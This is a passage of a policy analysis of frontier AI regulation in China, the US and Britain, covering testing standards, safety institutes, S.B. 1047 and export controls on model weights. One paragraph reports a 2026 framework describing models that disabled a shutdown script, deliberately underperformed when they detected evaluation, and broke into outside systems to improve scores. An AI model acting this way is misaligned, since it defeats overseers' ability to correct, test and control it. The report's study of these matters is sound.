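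A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), followed on 1 November 2025. It keeps the 5% limit on data sources and the 90% pass rate for answers among its main requirements. It moves the other figures in the table, unchanged, to an appendix "for reference", and combines the keyword and classifier checks on answers into one. It also adds duties to inspect models for hidden backdoors and to secure models that run on users' devices.

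### A worked example

Suppose a company's reviewers read 4,000 items of training data and find prohibited content in 130. The pass rate is 96.75%, which is enough. They put 1,000 questions to the model and object to 84 of the answers, for a pass rate of 91.6%, which is also enough. The model refuses 288 (96%) of the 300 questions it must refuse. But it also refuses 21 (7%) of the 300 questions it must answer, which exceeds the limit of 15 (5%).

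The company could retrain the model to refuse less often, but the model might then answer more of the forbidden questions too. It already answers 12 of those, and the limit is 15.

A sample of 1,000 questions is large enough to give reliable results. A model that gives bad answers 8% of the time will pass about 99 times in 100, and one that gives them 12% of the time will fail about 97 times in 100.

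The weakness is that each test averages over very different risks. In a bank of 500 questions that the model should refuse, a company needs to include only 20 on promoting terrorism. A model that answered all 20 and refused the rest would have a refusal rate of 96%, and would usually pass on a sample of 300. Officials may catch this in their own tests, but such a model could still meet the published thresholds.

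### What the tests leave out

TC260-003 mentions more extreme dangers in one sentence. It tells providers to pay attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on risks such as its use to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. TC260 specified no test to go with this sentence, and the 2025 national standard has no equivalent.

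The listed risks overlap slightly with these dangers. Assessors would probably count instructions for a bomb as prohibited content, for example. But the tests in the Chinese standards measure whether a model gives an unacceptable answer to a single question. The standards contain no tests of weapons uplift, which measure how much further people get with the model than without it. They also contain no tests of cyber ability, in which the assessor gives the model tools and a network to attack, or of the risk of losing control, which involves checking whether the model behaves differently when it can tell that someone is testing it.

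Refusals are also weak protection once a developer publishes a model's weights, as many Chinese developers do, because users can retrain the model to stop refusing. A model can therefore pass every test in the table and still be dangerous after someone downloads and retrains it.

### Frontier risks in later documents, 2025 to 2026

Chinese officials have written much more about these dangers since 2024, mostly in non-binding documents. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in 2024, is voluntary guidance. Its second edition, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles and warned that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

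The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, includes its first article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening risk monitoring and assessment, but does not require developers to test for particular dangers. The rules on human-like services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover companion chatbots and similar products and mainly address emotional dependence, self-harm and the protection of children. In the same month, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities had begun to build a safety benchmark for models. The benchmark addresses concerns including data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

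The tone changed in September 2026, when the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). TC260 published the third edition of its framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the same month. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, that deliberately did worse on tests when they detected an evaluation, and that broke into real outside systems to improve their scores. It also warns that AI may begin to improve itself faster than people can foresee or control. It acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models and that developers can't update every copy.

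The most concrete proposal came from the Ministry of Commerce, which had earlier restricted exports of gallium and germanium, and the Ministry of Science and Technology. On 16 October 2026 they proposed requiring licences to export the core technology of leading models, including their weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) gives three alternative thresholds: 10^26 operations of training compute, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports a further condition, that the developer trained the model on "important data", which the CAC defines as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety.

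No released Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations by 20 October, and the largest were at about 2 × 10^25, according to ChinaTalk. Four had more than two trillion parameters. The second threshold covers models that use only a small part of their network for each token. One version of Alibaba's Qwen has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses 95 billion for each token. Only those 95 billion count in the formula for training compute, so the model would need about 175 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26.

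The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control. The draft licensing rules would also ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. They would not cover open-source technology that is already public, and other open-source exports could receive automatic licences. Companies must already register exports of the listed technologies, but the licensing rules were still a draft in mid-November. The proposal does not require developers to test a model before launching it in China.

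As of early November, China apparently had no requirement to test models for weapons uplift or loss of control, though standards for such tests may follow. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that China's state planning agency said at the time that it was speeding up new safety standards for developers.

### Approval regime or content control

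The procedure supports the view that China has the first working approval regime for AI models. Before the public can use a service, officials at two levels test it with access to the model behind the filters, and they can refuse it a filing number. 贾 concedes in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平* that TC260-003 is not binding, but argues that it set out the content of an algorithm safety assessment at the national level for the first time and let China start learning from practice. Officials could add questions about pathogens or malware to the tests without a new law.

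That would not be enough to control catastrophic risk. The Measures would still exempt models that a company uses internally or offers only abroad, and extra questions would still test only a model's answers, not what it can do with tools. The standards also require only a new in-house assessment after an important change to a model. In their introduction to the State Administration for Market Regulation standard, CSET's translators doubt that its stricter measures are enforceable when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

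The public also learns little from the system. Antipov (2026), in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, a press article citing someone else's count, reports that only nine of 857 releases had a public risk assessment before launch. That count would miss reports that companies gave only to the regulator. Even so, outsiders who see only a filing number can't judge how rigorous the official tests are.

On the evidence so far, the assessment controls which chatbots can launch publicly but is a weak check on catastrophic risk. The clearest sign of Chinese developers reducing a dangerous capability came after the export proposal. In November 2026, Ding and Anderson reported that Tencent had cut cyber functions from its Hy4 model before release, that Moonshot had done much the same to Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that Alibaba had withheld the weights of its newest Qwen model. The companies may have had reasons other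 than the proposal, since the security firm CrowdStrike had just reported that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. But three years of launch assessments had given them little reason to measure offensive cyber ability.

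## First attempts to require testing in the United States and Britain, 2023 to January 2025

Unlike China, neither the United States nor Britain gave its officials the power to keep a model off the market. The American government began by demanding information.

### Reports under the Defense Production Act

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so he relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president ensure that American industry can supply the country's defence. The Act also lets the government demand information from companies so that it can study what they can produce.

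*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) covered "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as general models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at seriously dangerous tasks. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model with added safeguards still met the definition.

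The order also set reporting thresholds that would apply until the Commerce Department chose its own. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Biological models are usually much smaller than chatbots, but they could in principle help someone design a pathogen. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power if its machines were in one data centre, were connected at more than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

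A cluster of that size needs about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 16-bit precision. At half their peak speed, the chips would perform 10^26 operations in about 23 days. A hundred H100s would reach the biological threshold in the same time.

Developers had to report their training plans, who held the weights and how they protected the training and the weights from theft or tampering. They also had to report the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence operations and self-replication only if they had tested for those dangers.

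The order required companies to report to the government but did not require them to get approval before releasing a model. A company could have told the government that its model could help a novice make a weapon and released it the next day without breaching the order.

The order also required the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make American cloud providers report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models. This was an early attempt to monitor remote access.

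### The plan for quarterly reports

On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the developers it had identified. In September it proposed turning this single survey into a permanent reporting system (Federal Register, 2024). Each quarter, a company would tell BIS about any training run or cluster it planned for the next six months that exceeded the thresholds. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

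The proposal kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and left biological models to a separate survey. It raised the connection-speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second and no longer required the machines to be in a single data centre. It also defined training to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so developers couldn't exclude those stages when counting operations.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies that is about 330 hours each, a small burden for firms that could afford such clusters. But BIS acknowledged that 10^26 operations was more than developers had used for almost any model then in service, so the system would mainly have given officials notice of the next generation of models.

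Because BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, it had to justify requiring safety reports as a way to gather information about the defence industry. It argued that arms manufacturers would build these models into their products, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and secure, and whether enemies could misuse them. The Act also makes the answers confidential, so the public would not have learned what the companies' tests found.

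### Bletchley and the two institutes

Britain chose to test models by agreement with their developers. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a general declaration on AI safety, according to the UK AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*. A smaller group joined a separate statement on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, not including China, as well as the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. In a UK government statement (2023), the summit's chair described the result as an agreement to "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release.

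Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By February 2024 it had about two dozen researchers, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). The trade association techUK (2024) said that the institute was not a regulator and did not intend to certify models as safe or unsafe. It would keep its methods confidential so that developers couldn't prepare for the tests, and publish only selected results. Developers would still decide whether to release their models.

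In April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four major developers that had promised the institute access to their models before release had not yet provided it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The institute had no legal power to require access.

The American government set up its own AI Safety Institute within NIST after Biden's order. On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to their major new models before and after release. It also planned to work closely with its British counterpart in suggesting safety improvements to the companies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published results in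 November and December.

But the agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The American institute couldn't force a company to hand over a model, allow enough time for testing, fix a problem or delay a release. It also had no agreement at that point with Google, Meta or xAI.

### The Seoul commitments

At the next summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies made more detailed promises. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists China's Zhipu and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates among the companies. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model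 reached them. If a company could not keep the risk below its threshold, it promised not to develop or deploy the model.

However, each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, companies were to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and explain how outsiders took part in their assessments, "if at all". A company could therefore meet the second commitment by explaining that no outsider took part.

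Four more companies joined later, but only 12 companies had published a framework by March 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR also notes in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* that IBM only summarised its existing practices. The summit led many large developers to write down their rules, but nobody could penalise a company that missed the deadline or ignored its own framework.

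### California's S.B. 1047

California's legislature tried to make such promises enforceable. In late August 2024 it passed S.B. 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

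The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They also included harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime.

Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down promptly. The shutdown duty applied only to training and copies under the developer's control, so it did not cover weights that others had downloaded. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol that described its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. It had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and give the state's attorney general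 the full version on request.

Before releasing a model, or using it internally for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm. It also had to record its tests in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill prohibited such use or release. But no official had to approve the developer's judgment first, and the developer had up to 30 days after release to submit its signed statement of compliance.

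From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights. The attorney general could have sued for damages or asked a court to order a company to stop. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the model's computing cost, or 30% for a later violation.

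Wiener argued that the bill only wrote into law what large companies had already promised, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. This was partly true, because the Seoul commitments already included a safety framework and a promise to hold back dangerous models, but they did not require an audit or let a state sue. He also argued that legislators should act before a disaster happened. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill.

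The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), argued that the bill would stifle innovation and threaten California's position as the industry's global centre. The argument is weaker for start-ups, because few could spend $100 million on one training run and so reach the bill's cost threshold. Developers of open-weight models had a better reason to worry, because they would have had to assess how other people might modify a model after release. Among the leading companies, OpenAI opposed the bill and wanted federal rules instead, while Anthropic told the governor after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

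### The governor's veto and smaller models

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and accepted that the state might need its own law. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it set strict standards for even the basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. On the same day he announced that outside experts would help the state with its next steps, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

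Newsom was right that S.B. 1047 missed smaller, specialized models. Biden's order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, a thousand times lower than its general one, and the bill had nothing similar. The bill let a state agency reset the compute threshold from 2027, but not remove the $100 million minimum training cost. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, training a model with 10^23 operations costs about $70,000, so the agency could not have brought a model of that size under the law.

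Because of the minimum cost, the bill would also have covered fewer general models of a given size as computing became cheaper. At the same prices, a developer would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach the $100 million minimum. If prices halved, it would have needed about 2.9 × 10^26.

DeepSeek's V3, released three months after the veto, also appears to support Newsom in part, because it confirms that a fixed threshold becomes outdated. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the bill's threshold. But the American models that V3 nearly matched were mostly below 10^26 too, so V3 does not show that small models are as dangerous as the much larger ones the bill was meant to cover, and Newsom's message gives no example of a small model that was.

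The gap was a better reason to amend the bill than to veto it. Legislators could have copied the lower threshold for biological models from Biden's order. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* describes an earlier draft with a second test besides compute, which covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That test would have covered efficient general models, though probably not specialised biological ones.

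Newsom's suggestion of considering where a system is used would not have closed the gap either, because someone who asks an ordinary chatbot for help with a pathogen is not using it in a hospital or a power station. The danger comes from what the model can do, and leaving the largest models unregulated does not make smaller ones safer. A year later Newsom signed S.B. 53, which also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

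### The end of federal reporting

President Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office (CounselStack, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). The revocation ended the reporting requirements for developers and cluster owners, and the instruction to propose reporting rules for cloud providers. BIS had not completed its rule on quarterly reports. Within days, Trump issued a second order directing senior White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025).

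The Defense Production Act did not change, and an earlier executive order had given BIS its power to collect information. A later president could therefore order new surveys of AI developers without asking Congress. The American institute also stayed open, and the government renamed it CAISI later in 2025. It could still test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, but only while the two companies agreed.

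## The AI Diffusion Rule and the first control on model weights, January to May 2025

On 13 January 2025, one week before President Trump revoked Biden's order on safety tests, BIS released the AI Diffusion Rule, the outgoing administration's broadest export rule. It extended chip licensing to the whole world and put the weights of frontier models on the control list for the first time. Exporters had until 15 May to comply, but the new administration dropped the rule two days earlier, so no company had to follow it. It is still the most comprehensive American attempt to decide who may hold frontier models and where anyone may train them.

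### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains why officials wanted a worldwide rule. Some Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where the exports needed no licence. Officials had begun to worry about large clusters as well as small shipments to hostile armies. They wanted a say wherever anyone other than close partners tried to collect enough chips to train a frontier model.

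The rule required a licence to send any chip in the top class, 3A090.a, to any country. It exempted many buyers, depending mainly on where they were headquartered.

The favoured group was the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. A company with its headquarters and data centre in these places could buy chips without a licence if it certified that it would not pass the chips to outsiders, or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a model covered by the new control on weights. An Indian company with a data centre in Germany did not qualify for this exception.

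For China, the other countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau, BIS kept its presumption of denial.

More than 100 countries fell between these two groups. They included India, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, as well as 16 of the EU's 27 members, among them Poland, Portugal and Greece.

### National quotas and exempt orders

BIS planned to approve licences for each country in the middle group until the chips licensed there reached a cumulative 790 million TPP over 2025 to 2027, and to refuse them after that. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the quota would have covered about 50,000 H100s. It would have covered only about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each.

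Every country in the group had the same quota, whether it was India or Malta. A government that gave the United States security assurances could double its quota.

Exporters could ship each customer up to 26.9 million TPP of chips in a calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence if they notified BIS. These chips didn't count towards the national quota, which covered only licensed exports.

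| Limit for the middle group | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt orders, per customer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National quota, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| National quota with government assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One nationally validated operator in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One nationally validated operator in one country, 2027 | 5.064 billion | 320,000 |

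At half their peak speed, 1,700 H100s would need almost four years to perform 10^26 operations, so the exemption posed little risk unless buyers pooled their chips. The national quota was a weaker barrier to training, because a country that put all 50,000 H100s in one cluster could perform 10^26 operations in about 47 days at the same speed. BIS wrote that the quotas would let these countries develop any model short of the frontier, and it seems to have expected the frontier to move well past 10^26 before a country could fill its quota.

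### Validated operators and their security duties

A company that wanted a larger data centre could apply to become a "validated end user". BIS offered two kinds of approval.

Companies headquartered in the favoured group could apply for universal status, which covered data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries and Macau. They could place at most 25% of their AI computing power outside the group, and at most 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American cloud company with a million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 of them in Poland, more than Poland's whole quota.

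Companies from the middle group could also get national status, but they needed a separate approval for each country, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected a government-to-government agreement first. BIS set the ceilings so that each operator would stay about 12 months behind the largest training clusters. Chips bought under national status did not count against the national quota.

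Both kinds of operator had to meet U.S. government security standards for sensitive cloud systems, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Operators had to keep their servers in windowless rooms, have roving guards or an intrusion alarm with a response time of 15 minutes, and vet anyone who could enter unescorted. They could not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies. Twice a year, they had to report to BIS how many chips they had at each site.

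Applicants for national status also had to show they could verify that their chips had not moved to another country. BIS suggested measuring how quickly a machine responded to secure servers nearby. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip can't be much more than 200 kilometres from the server.

The duties for weights were stricter. An operator had to store controlled weights on devices that no other organisation used, and to limit how fast data could leave through any interface connected to those devices. If an interface was fast enough to leak the weights within six months, the operator could offer only a narrow service through it, such as answering prompts. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would leak in six months at about 63 kilobytes per second, and in 13 minutes over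 an unrestricted link of 10 gigabits per second.

### What control number 4E091 covered

Entry 4E091 covered the unpublished weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations, including those used in fine-tuning. BIS estimated the total using the same approximation as the European Commission.

BIS's count also covered distillation, which the Commission's count largely omits. If more than 10% of a model's training used unpublished data generated by another model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it. A model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, mostly on unpublished data from a closed model trained with 8 × 10^25, would therefore have counted as at least 1.2 × 10^26 and come under the control.

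Sending such weights to any country required a licence, but BIS exempted entities in the favoured group. A company from that group could also hold weights in a middle-group country if its facility there met the security requirements. BIS applied a presumption of denial to licence applications for end users headquartered outside the favoured group. A Polish bank, for example, could not have expected a licence to run a controlled American model on its own servers, but it could have used a copy in a data centre that an American company ran in Poland.

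A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to models made abroad on controlled chips. A French developer that trained a model with 10^26 operations on H100s in France would have needed the US government's permission to send the weights to an Indian customer. Fine-tuning the model afterwards on uncontrolled chips would not have removed this requirement.

BIS also warned American cloud providers that a foreign company's American subsidiary could train a model on rented machines in the United States, receive the weights there and send them to its parent. Providers now had to ask whether such customers planned to do this, and could be liable for helping if they ignored the risk.

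The rule left two kinds of access open. Anyone outside the United States could still use a controlled model through an app or programming interface, because the weights stayed with the provider. Companies from the favoured group also did not need deemed export licences for their permanent regular employees, so a Chinese engineer at an American developer could keep working with its weights. The government was much stricter in June 2026, when it blocked non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models.

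### Published weights and the rising threshold

US export rules generally do not cover "published" technology or software, which its owner has made available to the public without restricting further distribution. BIS applied this principle to weights, so a developer could put a model of any size on the internet without a licence, and anyone could then send it anywhere.

Under the control entry, the exemption also covered models that other people made from published ones, unless the additional training exceeded both 2.5 × 10^25 operations and 25% of the training total. The rule's introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, and BIS did not correct the discrepancy before it dropped the rule.

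The Bureau of Industry and Security saw no point in controlling a closed model that was weaker than one anybody could download, so it added a clause that could raise the threshold. The clause exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take, using the most efficient published methods, to train a model as capable as the best open one. If that number rose to 3 × 10^26, for example, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would no longer be controlled. Later gains in efficiency would not bring the threshold down again.

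The clause was flawed because it compared training operations when its purpose was to compare capability. If a developer published a model that matched the frontier with only 5 × 10^24 training operations, along with its method, the threshold would not move, because matching that model would take far fewer than 10^26 operations. A closed model trained less efficiently with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would remain controlled even if it were weaker. DeepSeek came close to creating this situation on 20 January 2025, a week after BIS released the rule, when it published the weights of its R1 reasoning model and a description of its training.

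### The case for controlling weights

The argument for controlling weights is that letting one copy reach China would give away most of what the chip controls were protecting, even if tens of thousands of chips were kept out. Training a model with 10^26 operations would take 20,000 H100s about 117 days, and on Heim and Koessler's 2024 assumptions it would cost about $70 million. If the model has a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, its weights fit on a one-terabyte drive, and two servers with eight H100s each have enough memory to run it.

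The loss is also permanent, since the developer can't recall a stolen copy or stop its holder from removing the safeguards. BIS gave the example of a terrorist group that obtained a frontier model and would keep all the model's abilities indefinitely. BIS wanted to review export applications for weights much more strictly than those for small numbers of chips, because it considered even one leak very dangerous and further copying hard to prevent.

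BIS also saw some value in delay. It expected other countries to build equally capable models eventually, and it did not try to control models behind the frontier. It wanted time to understand each generation's risks and prepare safeguards before the weights spread.

Someone who steals a model's weights still needs many chips to serve millions of users or train a successor, but a group that wants help with one pathogen or one cyberattack needs far fewer.

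### Theft, open models and the limits of a licence

The ease of copying weights is also the best argument against relying on a licence. A licence requirement works only on companies that apply for one. It doesn't stop thieves, who can send weights as a file, without having to move heavy servers past customs officers as chip smugglers do. The Bureau of Industry and Security believed that developers already held their most advanced closed weights closely, so there were few lawful transfers to stop.

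Developers' ability to resist theft was already in doubt. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the American research institute RAND in May 2024, described 38 ways to attack a developer and five levels of security. The first level should stop amateurs, the second should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets, and the third should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The fourth should stop most operations by the states with the most capable hackers, and the fifth should stop even the operations those states care about most. RAND thought no developer could yet reach the fifth level, and that reaching it would require help from national security agencies.

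Developers have since improved their protection of model weights but have not claimed to solve the problem. On 22 May 2025, nine days after the government dropped the Diffusion Rule, Anthropic announced stronger protection for the weights of its Claude Opus 4 model, including limits on outgoing data like those BIS had wanted. Anthropic designed these measures mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, not a sophisticated state that specifically targeted the company.

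Weak security is a good reason for the rule's conditions on storing weights, several of which resemble RAND's advice. But those conditions applied only to exported copies and to validated operators. An American developer that kept its weights in the United States and never sought validated status had no new security duty, although its servers would have been an obvious target. 4E091 made sense as a standard for copies held abroad, but it was incomplete as protection against Chinese intelligence services because most of the weights were in the United States.

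A competitor can also use distillation to copy part of a model's ability without taking its weights. In late January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. BIS's rules for counting operations could bring a distilled model under the control, but only if the developer did not publish it and had used chips subject to US rules. The rule did not restrict the service that supplied the original model's answers.

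Because the rule exempted open weights, a company that could not send a frontier model to a secure data centre owned by an Indian bank could still post the same model online, where anyone, including the Chinese army, could download it. BIS defended the exemption on the grounds that, at the time, it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged the best open models to be weaker than the best closed ones. It also valued the uses of open models, such as building translation tools and letting small research groups study safety.

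BIS was following a July 2024 report that Biden's 2023 order had commissioned. In it, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of the Commerce Department, concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting open weights, but did not rule out later restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence on the risk open models add beyond that of closed models and existing tools such as search engines, and be ready to act if that risk grew.

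Later events weakened the factual basis for the exemption more than its political support. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. If that is right, controls on closed weights delay access to similar capabilities by only months, and the delay is valuable only if governments use it to prepare. But the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to release open models, and China's draft rules of October 2026 also exempt open-source technology that is already public.

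A ban on publication would also have faced legal difficulties. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled 2–1 that export rules on encryption source code violated the right to free speech. The full court withdrew the decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. Whether weights count as speech is unsettled, since people can't usefully read a trillion numbers the way they can read source code.

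### Objections from companies and governments

The chip quotas drew most of the criticism. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD argued that the restrictions could push countries to buy AI technology from China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that the rule had sent 120 nations a message that they "couldn't necessarily count on us to provide the AI they want and need".

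All three companies sold products that the rule would have restricted. Their argument also depended on China having chips to sell. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most of them inside China. That makes a rapid switch to Chinese suppliers unlikely in 2025. The companies' argument is stronger over a longer period, because a government planning data centres for the next decade might reasonably avoid a supplier that could cut its quota every year.

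Governments objected to the ranking of countries. The European Commission argued that the rule would have damaged American diplomacy by reducing dozens of countries to "second-tier status", and that EU members should be able to buy the chips without limits, ABC News reported. Although the EU is a single market, a French company could have bought chips for a site in France without a licence, while a Polish company building in Poland would have depended on the quota, the small-order exemption or national validation. Poland was also a NATO ally, and BIS never explained publicly what each middle-group country lacked.

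Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) notes that some AI companies publicly supported the rule. Anthropic, one of these supporters, asked the government in April 2025 to keep the three groups but reduce how many chips middle-group customers could buy without a licence, because smugglers might split large purchases into small ones. It also wanted countries with strong safeguards to be able to get more chips through agreements with Washington. Anthropic had an interest too, because it developed closed models and had Chinese competitors.

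The two sides also disagreed about the burden on companies. BIS estimated that the rule would add only about 800 filings. That figure excludes the larger costs of guarding and auditing data centres, and of losing sales that a quota would have prevented.

### From non-enforcement to rescission

On 13 May 2025, as President Trump visited the Middle East, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and that BIS would not enforce it in the meantime. As Swanson reports in *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS objected to the rule's burden on industry, strain on relations with second-tier countries and effect on American innovation. It did not try to rebut the case for controlling weights. Kessler promised a replacement that would share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" and keep it from adversaries.

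After the announcement, the export regulations still contained the rule's worldwide licence requirement, national quotas and control number 4E091, because the rule had formally taken effect on 13 January and only the deadline for compliance was in May. In practice, exporters went back to the previous rules. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) summarises these as requiring licences for exports to about 40 countries, and to companies from China and other embargoed countries wherever those companies are located.

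BIS's promise not to enforce the rule gave companies some protection, but less than a repeal would have, because a later administration could have changed the policy and the government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty. A court would probably have been reluctant to punish an exporter for relying on a public announcement. Planning was a bigger problem, because a company building a data centre in Malaysia or Poland did not know what limits would apply when the centre opened.

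The Commerce Department sent the first known draft of a replacement rule to other agencies in late February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. The draft would have sped up approval for orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Owners of clusters with 200,000 or more would have needed assurances from their governments and had to invest in American AI infrastructure. The draft based its limits on project size rather than a fixed ranking of countries, but it could have been more expensive for large foreign buyers than the Diffusion Rule.

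BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, 18 months after announcing that it would, in the same document that restricted remote access to chips. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), BIS wrote that the rule "has never been enforced". 4E091, the control on model weights, existed only because of the Diffusion Rule, so the rescission should have ended it too.

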